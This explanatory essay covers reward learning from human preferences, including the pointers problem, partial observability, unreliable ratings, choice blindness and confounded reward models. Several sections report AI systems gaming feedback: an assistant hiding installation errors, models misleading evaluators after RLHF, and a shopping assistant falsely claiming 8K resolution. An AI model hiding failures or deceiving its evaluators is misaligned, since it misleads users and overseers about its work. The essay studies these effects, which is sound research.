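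The third premise is that an AI's model of the world may differ from a person's. Describing everything in terms of physics would not remove the mismatch, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which variables, if any, in the world or in another model of it correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but if it keeps its own, the things the person cares about may not be defined in it.

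### Ghosts, depression and trees

A variable that someone values may have no counterpart in reality. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist. One commenter saw no difficulty, because wanting ghosts to be happy if they exist requires no action if they don't. Abram Demski, the AI safety researcher from whom Wentworth took the term "pointers", answered with a harder case, in which someone's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives all depend on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she would not know what to do and wouldn't trust her own first reaction. Even a system that predicted that reaction perfectly would not have identified what she values.

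Other variables have several counterparts in the AI's model. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as one condition that causes many symptoms. Demski imagines an AI that tracks each problem but has no single variable for depression. If a drug improved someone's sleep but not her mood, the AI's data would not determine whether her depression had lifted, since that depends on what people mean by the word. The AI could make people believe that depression had been cured without giving them what they wanted.

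A variable may also have exactly one counterpart that nobody can locate. Trees are a real pattern in the world, because examining one tells you something about the others, and Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice the pattern. A trained network may well contain a variable for trees, or for pain. But designers can't make that variable the system's goal unless they can find it among the network's millions of numbers. Armstrong's test of whether an internal variable predicts an external one might help them find it, but the test can't be applied to ghosts because there is no external variable to predict.

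### How a good appearance passes for a preference

Suppose the woman looking at pictures takes one point off a world for every death she sees. In the first world, soldiers kill 1,000 people and confiscate cameras, so only one set of pictures in 200 shows the deaths. In the second, a bridge collapses and kills ten people, and every set shows the deaths. Her ratings average −1,000/200, or −5, for the first world and −10 for the second. A system trained to predict her ratings will rank the massacre above the accident.

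If the system then tries to improve the first world, it can raise the rating from −5 to −1 by saving 800 of the 1,000 people. It can get the same rating by saving nobody and reducing the share of sets that show the killings to one in 1,000, which may well be easier.

She would need to know which pictures to distrust, because being equally suspicious of all of them would not help. If she took three more points off every world for harms she might have missed, the averages would be −8 and −13, in the same order as before.

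The hypotheses "she prefers fewer killings" and "she prefers killings that stay out of the pictures" predict the same ratings when the killings are visible. When the killings are hidden, the second predicts her ratings better, so more ratings of the same kind only strengthen the evidence for the spurious preference. Demski makes the general point that feedback cannot discourage a system from modelling the process that produces the feedback, because a system that does so scores very well. A designer might try to define the preference over whatever causes the pictures, but would then have to specify which cause.

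Another option is to ask people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. Wentworth thinks this would work for perfect reasoners with accurate models of the world. But real people can't foresee all of an action's consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. A medieval farmer's model, for example, would have had no place for genetic engineering.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

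Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that the usual way of training on comparisons can have this effect. They assume that the AI sees everything that happens, while the person sees only a log, and that the same events always produce the same log. She forms a belief about what happened and compares logs by the value she expects, following the softmax. The training method wrongly assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each sequence of events s looks to her:

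G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here O(s) is the log that s produces, B is the probability she gives to each possible sequence s′ after reading the log, and G is the true value of that sequence.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. It can add a command that suppresses error messages. To the user, success is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because she dislikes having errors hidden from her. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped early or hidden a failure. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values such a log at −2, the average of the two. In the table, the installation is assumed to succeed half the time.

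| What the assistant does | True value | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Training favours hiding the errors. To prevent this, she would have to believe that the probability of a hidden failure is more than five in six when the log shows no errors. But that suspicion would make her underrate an assistant that honestly stopped after the driver.

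Lang and colleagues proved that if training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy looks worse, the chosen policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the person overestimates it more than she would overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, she underestimates it less, but the policy achieves this by spending effort on making a good impression. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The proof rests on a simple identity:

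apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If one policy looks better than another but is actually worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this as an inequality, in which the gain from misjudgement must be at least as large as the loss in true value. This holds whether or not the assistant intends to deceive anyone. In the table, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from misjudgement and loses 0.5 points of true value.

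The result depends on the user not knowing how the assistant behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true values of that policy would be equal on average. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't follow the softmax, but they expect that this doesn't reduce the problem.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in experiments that gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a question-answering task and by 18.3 per cent on a programming task. They could see the whole answer but lacked the time or skill to check it.

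*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see product features that customers couldn't. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised customers' satisfaction, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. In one case, the assistant falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had that resolution. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the assistant, both satisfaction and true value rose. A language model played the customers in training, though a study with human participants also favoured the new method. The method suits purchases, where it is fairly clear which outcomes to show. In the case of the woman with the pictures, somebody would first have to know to include the genocide in the simulation.

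### Correcting for what people believed

Designers could also model what the person believed when she gave her feedback. Lang and colleagues proved that this may not be enough, even if the designers know her beliefs exactly. They can learn from her comparisons only the average value she expects given each log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, her choices fit the true values of 11 for both, but they also fit a value of 1 without suppression and 21 with it. A system that inferred the second pair would have a strong incentive to suppress errors.

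In some other cases, her comparisons determine the values of all outcomes, up to a constant. Small mistakes about her beliefs then cause only small mistakes about her values. The researchers tested both methods on four cases with a simulated person. Modelling her beliefs led to the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck, and the standard method led to it in none.

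No real person has a probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs by how strongly a person thinks certain features are present. In its example, a reviewer judges pieces of code by their validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. She misses a vulnerability in one piece. If she never notices a vulnerability in any piece, her ratings are compatible with any attitude toward vulnerabilities, including liking them.

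One more example can fix this. Suppose she gives 1 to the piece with the vulnerability she missed, believing that the piece is valid and has none of the other features. She then gives −4 to another valid piece after spotting a vulnerability in it. A designer who knows what she believed about each piece can infer that a vulnerability lowers her rating by 5, and can correct the first rating from 1 to −4. We would treat Bernard Williams's man with the petrol the same way, since his choice makes sense once we know he thought it was gin.

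The correction works only if the designer knows which features the reviewer cares about, which ones the reviewer thought were present and which ones actually were. Working this out is a large part of the pointers problem. Lang and Forré propose that future experiments try using the internal features of a large AI model, if a simple linear translation can turn them into human ones.

Sometimes the learning system must infer hidden facts, such as what a user intends. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves bounds on the resulting error in the learned rewards. More comparisons reduce the error from a limited sample, but not the error from a faulty model of the hidden facts. The proof requires that the hidden state does not depend too strongly on its own past, because otherwise the system's mistakes can build up.

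### Models that people would trust

Demski points out that knowing exactly how someone judges worlds would not solve the problem either, because a search for the world she would rate highest finds the one that looks best to her, which may not be the best one. Designers would also need to define what it means for her to evaluate a world more fully than she can. One proposal is to have AI systems debate in front of her, each pointing out flaws in the other's plans. This protects her only if every terrible plan has a flaw that somebody could explain to her. Armstrong has conjectured that this is true, but nobody has proved it.

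Wentworth favours translation as a way to handle the mismatch between human and AI models. A system would look in its own model for whatever corresponds to each variable in the human's model, and report an error if it found nothing. Demski thinks that even the best available translation may be poor, and that people may not want a system to rely on it. He proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, according to people's own beliefs, track what they care about.

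A person may reasonably trust a distinguished psychiatrist more than herself to judge how depressed someone is. She need not share the psychiatrist's theory of depression if she believes the psychiatrist's judgements are closer to the truth than hers. An AI could earn the same kind of trust. Demski specifies that the AI's estimates must match the truth, as far as the person can tell, rather than her own estimates, because an AI that aimed to match hers could succeed by fooling her.

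This is an attractive answer to the depression case because it lets the AI use a better theory than hers without abandoning what she meant. But she can't check the estimates against the truth directly, so she has to judge the AI by its design and its record. An AI that benefited from her trust could try to make both look better than they are. Demski recognises the wider danger that an AI will manipulate people into being easier to satisfy. One partial remedy he considers is to have the AI serve each person's values as they were just before it acted, which removes most of the benefit of changing them.

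### Do capable models already know what people mean?

One commenter on Wentworth's essay expected a very capable AI to understand what people mean by their words, and even what they would want those words to mean on reflection. Another observed that language models largely do this already. If you ask a robot controlled by one to pass the butter, it passes the dish on the table instead of looking for butter farther away. This is good evidence that these models have close counterparts to many everyday human concepts.

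An AI's concepts may match a person's less well for less familiar things. A third commenter suggested that an AI's concept of a fusion power generator might cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion, while a person's concept includes safety features that she would never think to mention.

Even a perfect match would not make the concept the system's goal. Wentworth imagines an AI trained to maximise how often somebody presses a button. She promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what she wants and still give her a design with harmful side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button. The first commenter considered this a separate problem, of motivating a system to act on a concept it already has, but anyone who trains a system on people's preferences has to solve it.

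A model trained on code reviews may have one concept of a vulnerability and another of a vulnerability that the reviewer will notice. The reviewer cares about all vulnerabilities, but her ratings reflect only the ones she notices. Training on those ratings therefore favours the second concept, however well the model understands the first. A model that understands vulnerabilities better may also be better at writing ones that she misses.

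## Whether an answer expresses a preference

A reviewer who misses a vulnerability may still have a preference about vulnerabilities, but other people answer without having any preference. Someone asked to rate a chatbot's "Hi there!" from 1 to 100 will usually give a number, and a reward model will learn from it as if it showed what they want. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have worked hard on combining people's answers but have rarely checked whether those answers express preferences.

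### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the respondent forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context. A measurement artefact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or a text the respondent didn't read. A genuine preference reflects the respondent's real values or tastes, though she may not have fully worked it out. They would discard non-attitudes, fix the task when it produces artefacts, treat constructed preferences with caution, and train on genuine ones.

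The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. In 1964 he reported that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. Later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changes survey results.

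The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic provided evidence for constructed preferences in 1971, when they found that people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. For example, someone may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask for more money to give up the unlikely one. No single ranking of the two gambles fits both answers. Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking and build one from whatever seems relevant when somebody asks.

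Varying answers can still contain information. Suppose a person knows seven reasons for a policy and three against it, and answers according to whichever reason comes to mind first. If each is equally likely to come to mind, she will support the policy 70 per cent of the time, which reflects a real leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks answer A in 75 per cent of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. But they point out that answers also vary when people have no preference or are reacting to wording or order, and a reward model shouldn't learn that variation.

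### Four tests of consistency

A genuine preference should produce similar answers to equivalent questions. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose asking the same question at different times, in different words, and with the options in a different order. For each of these tests, they compute

consistency = (1/n) · Σ 1[r(x, c₁) = r(x, c₂)]

Here r(x, c) is the person's answer to question x under condition c, and the bracket equals 1 if her two answers match and 0 otherwise. On a 100-point scale, answers within 15 points of each other count as a match. The fourth test checks whether her answers to related questions, such as several about privacy, are consistent.

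A person can score high on consistency even if many of her answers are non-attitudes, because a random choice between two options will match her earlier answer half the time. If she has no view on 30 per cent of the questions and perfectly stable views on the rest, she will score about 85 per cent, with 70 points from her stable views and 15 from chance.

A low score doesn't prove that preferences are missing either. Someone who follows the softmax and values one answer a point above another picks it 73 per cent of the time, so she makes the same choice twice only 61 per cent of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about users, asked ten people to judge the same pairs of responses again after three days. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.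 These inconsistent judgements could reflect non-attitudes or weak preferences. More repetitions would help to distinguish the two, because a weak preference favours the same answer in the long run.

Some answers pass the tests without expressing a genuine preference. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can answer consistently, so a developer may think they value different things when they only understand the word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting this by interviewing people about how they read the question, or by checking whether the question works differently in different groups. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer will also pass a test of consistency over time unless the order of the answers changes. If Mara tells every interviewer that she wants to stop smoking, she may be consistent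 only because smokers have learned to say so.

A basic version of the test over time is cheap. If developers pay 50 cents for each of 10,000 ratings, repeating 5 per cent of them adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just repeat an answer they remember.

### Greetings rated twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers, for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This probably overstates how inconsistent people are, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same response. In the others, people may have been rating answers of different quality. An appendix gives a far larger count for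 PRISM, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, so the overall rate is unclear.

They then kept only the cases where the prompt, the response and the model that produced it were all the same. This left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, which they sorted by hand.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A suitable reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
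| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but not fully formed | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the person noticed a different quality each time. They couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores for the greeting.

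The proportions in the table don't show how common each kind is in PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The sorting is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but they had already counted the triviality of an exchange as a reason to call an answer a non-attitude. A person could have a preference even in a trivial exchange, for instance if she gives a greeting 100 when it appears beside three dull ones and 50 beside a wittier one.

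Ghafouri and colleagues say these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for AI. But only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and they classified none of those four as non-attitudes. A random score for a greeting probably does much less damage than a random score for a contested value.

### Similar requests with different ratings

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Seven pairs of requests had similar meanings, which gave 673 pairs of ratings after some exclusions. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these pairs.

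But Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to rate one request as more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. About 106 of the 240 gaps were in the expected direction, so those people may have read carefully. A stricter count gives 78 inconsistent cases, or 11.6 per cent. In 47 of them, someone rated equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, and in 31, someone rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher.

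The largest gap involved two requests for help with pushing a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels. The first mentioned overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first request 100 and the second 0. It is hard to see how any stable view of harm could produce that difference. Smaller gaps may be reasonable, since the average ratings were 80 for the first request and 65 for the second, and many people seem to have found the first worse.

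They may have been right. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, graded from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set. If the two reactor requests came from the same set, their wording differed because one was meant to be more harmful. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the gaps. They say that the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks, and that the rest could tell clearly harmful requests from harmless ones. Only 5 per cent of people gave very different ratings to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24 per cent for the reactor requests. People were therefore probably not clicking at random. But a harmless question takes little attention to judge, so people who were skimming could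 have produced the same pattern.

### Strict and lenient raters

Inconsistent answers would matter less if they cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, using a measure that compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary in general:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of her ratings of the same size

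The ratio is near 0 if a rater scores requests on the same theme alike, and near 1 if the theme makes no difference. The half of the raters with the lower ratios gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. *Position* reports this difference as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but removing the half with the higher ratios raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and recording whether most of them scored a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Their headline figure, that filtering flips the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, seems to be the sum of the two. Removing only the less consistent half flips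 11 per cent, and removing a random half would probably flip some close verdicts too.

Someone who rates everything as harmful will automatically pass a 15-point test, but she won't necessarily get a low ratio, because her ratings vary as little within random groups as within themes. However, the ratio is biased in favor of people who give a whole theme the same score.

Suppose two careful raters agree on which requests are worse but differ in how bad a request must be before they call it harmful. The strict rater rates four fifths of all requests 90, including all five about weapons, and the rest 10. The lenient rater rates a fifth of all requests 90, including the two most dangerous about weapons, and the rest 10. On the weapons theme, the strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.9, though both apply a fixed standard. The link between leniency and inconsistency may therefore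 come partly from the measure.

Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters, since age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that training on these answers produces useful chatbots. They suggest that the faults in the answers may be harmless in ordinary use, that models may learn the reliable patterns despite them, or that people's evaluations of the chatbots may have the same faults. They leave open whether filtering would give a better reward model.

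### Choice blindness

People sometimes fail to notice when an experimenter replaces the option they chose with the one they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. They noticed 13 per cent of the swaps as they happened, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

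Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with comparisons of chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, they saw a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and had to justify choosing it. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people detected none.

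In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this other answer as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted the justifications by what they referred to, mostly with the help of language models:

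| What the justification referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| Something in the answer the person had chosen | 69 |
| Something in the answer the person had rejected | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

People may still have had reasons for their original choices. In 69 cases, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen, even though the screen showed a different one. They seem to have remembered why they chose it without noticing the swap. Others may have noticed and said nothing, since nine people who had objected to none of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

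The experiment tests whether people recognise an answer after choosing it, not whether they had a reason for choosing it. A shopper can compare two shades of white paint in good light, choose the warmer one, and not notice at the till that the shop assistant has picked up the other tin. To find out whether her choice was arbitrary, an experimenter would have to show her both shades again on another day. Wu leaves that kind of test for future work.

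The 91 per cent is also not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers and the developers record the original click. The experiment does undermine the use of people's reasons as evidence of their preferences. In the 42 cases where people justified the rejected answer by its contents, a system that learned from their explanations would have learned reasons for a choice they never made.

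### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers, so Wu tested 15 models on 200 pairs each. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, going along with it at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six went along with it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

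This test was easier than the human version because each model's first answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate changed the most, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, while six models still almost always corrected the mistake.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider, the typical model switched 91 per cent of the time. A model that switches this readily gives poor evidence about which answer is better. The models Wu tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

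### Reversed labels

To see how much unreliable answers would harm a reward model, Wu took 160,800 existing comparisons and reversed a random share of them before training. The reversals did not come from the 50 participants.

When 10 per cent of the labels were reversed, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy in picking the answer people had preferred. With 30 per cent reversed, it lost 4.5 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16 per cent of labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at about 33 per cent. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage.

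Some of this is what we should expect from random errors. If people choose answer A with probability p and a share ε of the labels is reversed, A wins in the data with probability

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

For p = 0.73 and ε = 0.3, this is about 0.59. The gap in scores falls from 1 point to about 0.37, but A stays ahead. Random reversals bring the scores closer together without changing their order, as long as there is enough data and fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

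With limited data, the order also becomes less accurate. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt, and Wu scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the worse the picks were. With half reversed, they were no better than random, because such labels contain no information. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. This would happen with any scoring rule, since the best of 64 scores is usually higher than the best of two, but a developer could mistake the higher scores for better answers.

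Wu found that reversing the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did much less damage. This is worrying because people's answers are least reliable when comparisons are close. But Wu reversed all of these close comparisons, while people with no preference would answer at random and reverse only about half, so non-attitudes should do less harm than this.

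### Which questions are informative

Developers can also improve the evidence by choosing better questions. Suppose a robot that carries coffee across a desk has to learn whether its owner worries more about spills on her laptop or on herself. It could have her choose between a path that passes close to the laptop and one that passes close to her. If the two paths were equally close to the laptop and equally close to her, her choice wouldn't show which spill worries her more.

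Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, choose questions by mutual information, which here is the average amount by which the owner's answer reduces uncertainty about the weights she puts on different features. If the robot assigns equal probability to the two worries, and a 90% probability to her choosing the path that suits her worry, the first question provides 0.53 bits of information on average and the second provides none.

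The calculation assumes that the answer expresses a preference. If the owner has never thought about the question and answers at random, the robot will still become 90 per cent confident that the owner has one of the two worries. A formula that selects the most informative questions can't prevent this unless its choice model allows for people who have no view.

People may also overlook a feature when they answer. Merker and colleagues therefore had the system work out which features its owner had neglected in earlier demonstrations, ask about those, and tell her to focus on them. In a study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and the instruction helped the system learn the correct weights, and the instruction also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had told participants what the robot should optimize for.

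If the owner follows the instruction and compares two paths only by how close they come to her, the system cannot learn from her answers how much that distance matters compared with the safety of her laptop. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, learning with the instruction improved quickly and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all herself. The designer had decided what people should consider before they answered, and that decision could shape the preferences the system records.

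### Teaching people how to answer

Designers can go further and teach people to answer the way the choice model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with the same kind of driving game that Knox and colleagues used to compare two choice models, one based on a clip's total reward and the other on its regret.

The researchers first showed people each clip with either its sum of rewards or its regret beside it. People's answers moved towards the model based on the number shown. Designers can't do this in practice, because they would already have to know the reward function. The researchers then trained other participants to work out one of the two quantities themselves, which also moved their answers towards the intended model.

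Better agreement with a choice model didn't always lead to better learning. People trained to compare sums of rewards gave answers that fitted a model based on those sums more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse driving than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity that can remain when people compare sums. Training also didn't always carry over to a new task. People who had learned to use regret in the driving game showed no shift towards it in a new spaceship game, perhaps because they were tired.

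Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards sums of rewards. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to encourage a third model moved answers significantly towards regret instead, so a new wording may not have the effect its designers intend.

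The researchers say their method changes how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. They could say this because they had taught the participants what each event in the game was worth. It is harder to tell whether training has helped people report what they want or changed it when the preferences are their own. If a system asks Mara which morning has better immediate outcomes, she may choose the one with the cigarette. If it asks which morning reflects better decision-making, she may choose the one without. Her values could be the same in both cases, but the designer's choice of question would determine what the system learned about them.

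### Measuring a preference or making one

Someone can work out an answer for the first time without the question having created it. A person who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has to calculate the result, but any correct method gives 408. Similarly, if someone has never compared two flats but prefers the quieter one however an agent describes them, the agent has learned something that was already true of her. A preference constructed in response to a question is spurious only if other, equally reasonable ways of asking would have led the person to a different preference.

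Armstrong's short hypothetical questions are meant to satisfy this condition, and varying their wording is a direct way to check whether they do. If the answers change with the wording, a system can record the comparison as unsettled or ask about narrower matters on which the person has a view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest separate ratings for accuracy and clarity instead of one for overall quality, and an "unsure" option that people can choose without penalty.

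Sometimes the answer creates a preference that lasts. Wu cites experiments in which people who unknowingly accepted a swapped face favoured that face in later choices, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. From then on, such people could pass a test of whether their preference is stable over time, even though an experimenter had produced it by a trick.

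Repeated questions therefore can't show that a preference existed before the first one. A researcher can avoid the influence of earlier answers by asking each person in a large group only one version of a question and comparing the answers to each version. This shows how much the wording affects answers on average, but not how any one person would have answered the other version. If Mara's first interviewer asks about her lungs, she may decide on the spot to stop smoking. Her later answers may all agree, but they won't show what she would have decided if the interviewer had asked about her mornings instead.

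## Reward models that learn what merely accompanies preference

Suppose Mara asks a chatbot how to get through her first week without cigarettes and, of two answers, chooses the one with a plan for each day. Her preference is genuine, and she would choose the same answer tomorrow. But that answer is also longer and more confident than the other, and it opens by praising her decision to quit. If the answers people prefer are usually longer, a reward model can predict most of their choices from length alone. A model that does this will give a high score to a long answer with no plan in it.

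### What it takes to learn a cause

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison like a small medical trial. The treatment is a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and the outcome is the person's choice. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if she would choose y on seeing them and 0 if she would choose y′. She has such a choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers, but developers observe only a few. Three assumptions let them estimate the rest:

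- Consistency: the choice they record is the one she would make on seeing those texts.
- Unconfoundedness: which texts people see is unrelated to what they would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

It then follows that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′]

The left side is the share of all people who would choose y if they saw the pair. The right side is the share who chose y among those who did see the pair.

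Positivity can't hold in practice for whole texts, because nobody will ever see most possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a person's reward depends only on certain features of the text, such as correctness and length, and that every combination of those features can appear. A reward model can then score a new answer using old ones with the same features. But if every complete answer in the data is also long, we can't tell from the data whether people want completeness or length.

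Unconfoundedness tends to fail when people write their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask more specialist questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. Suppose that, whatever the question, experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 90 per cent of the time and other people do so 20 per cent.

| Question | Experts who chose the technical answer | Others who chose it | Everyone |
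|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83 of 100 |
| Everyday | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 27 of 100 |

A reward model trained without data on who is an expert can learn only from the last column. It will learn to favour technical answers to specialist questions, even though the kind of question doesn't affect anyone's choice. When a patient with no medical training asks about a rare disease, the model will estimate an 83 per cent chance that she wants the technical answer, when the correct figure is 20 per cent.

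If developers assigned the questions at random, so that experts judged half of each kind, the technical answer would win 55 times out of 100 in both rows. The kind of question would no longer seem to affect which answer people prefer, but the 55 per cent figure wouldn't match either group's preference. Telling the reward model which judges are experts would solve both problems, as long as both groups judge both kinds of question. If experts wrote every specialist question, there would be no evidence of what non-experts want from the answers.

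Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested what happens when two features are correlated, using UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. The last column of the table covers pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

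| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Conflicting pairs are probably harder at any correlation, because the answers' advantages partly cancel out. But accuracy on them fell by nearly seven points as the correlation rose, while accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test would miss most of the damage. Only conflicting pairs show how people trade one feature against the other. If the differences in scores follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, but only about 14 per cent at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63.

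### Pooling people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who is answering, what instructions they had, or a momentary lapse. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way on pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

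BC(a) = average over all options b of P(a beats b)

Training settles on scores for which each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. An option that wins more often must therefore get a higher score, since a lower score would mean fewer predicted wins. This proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.

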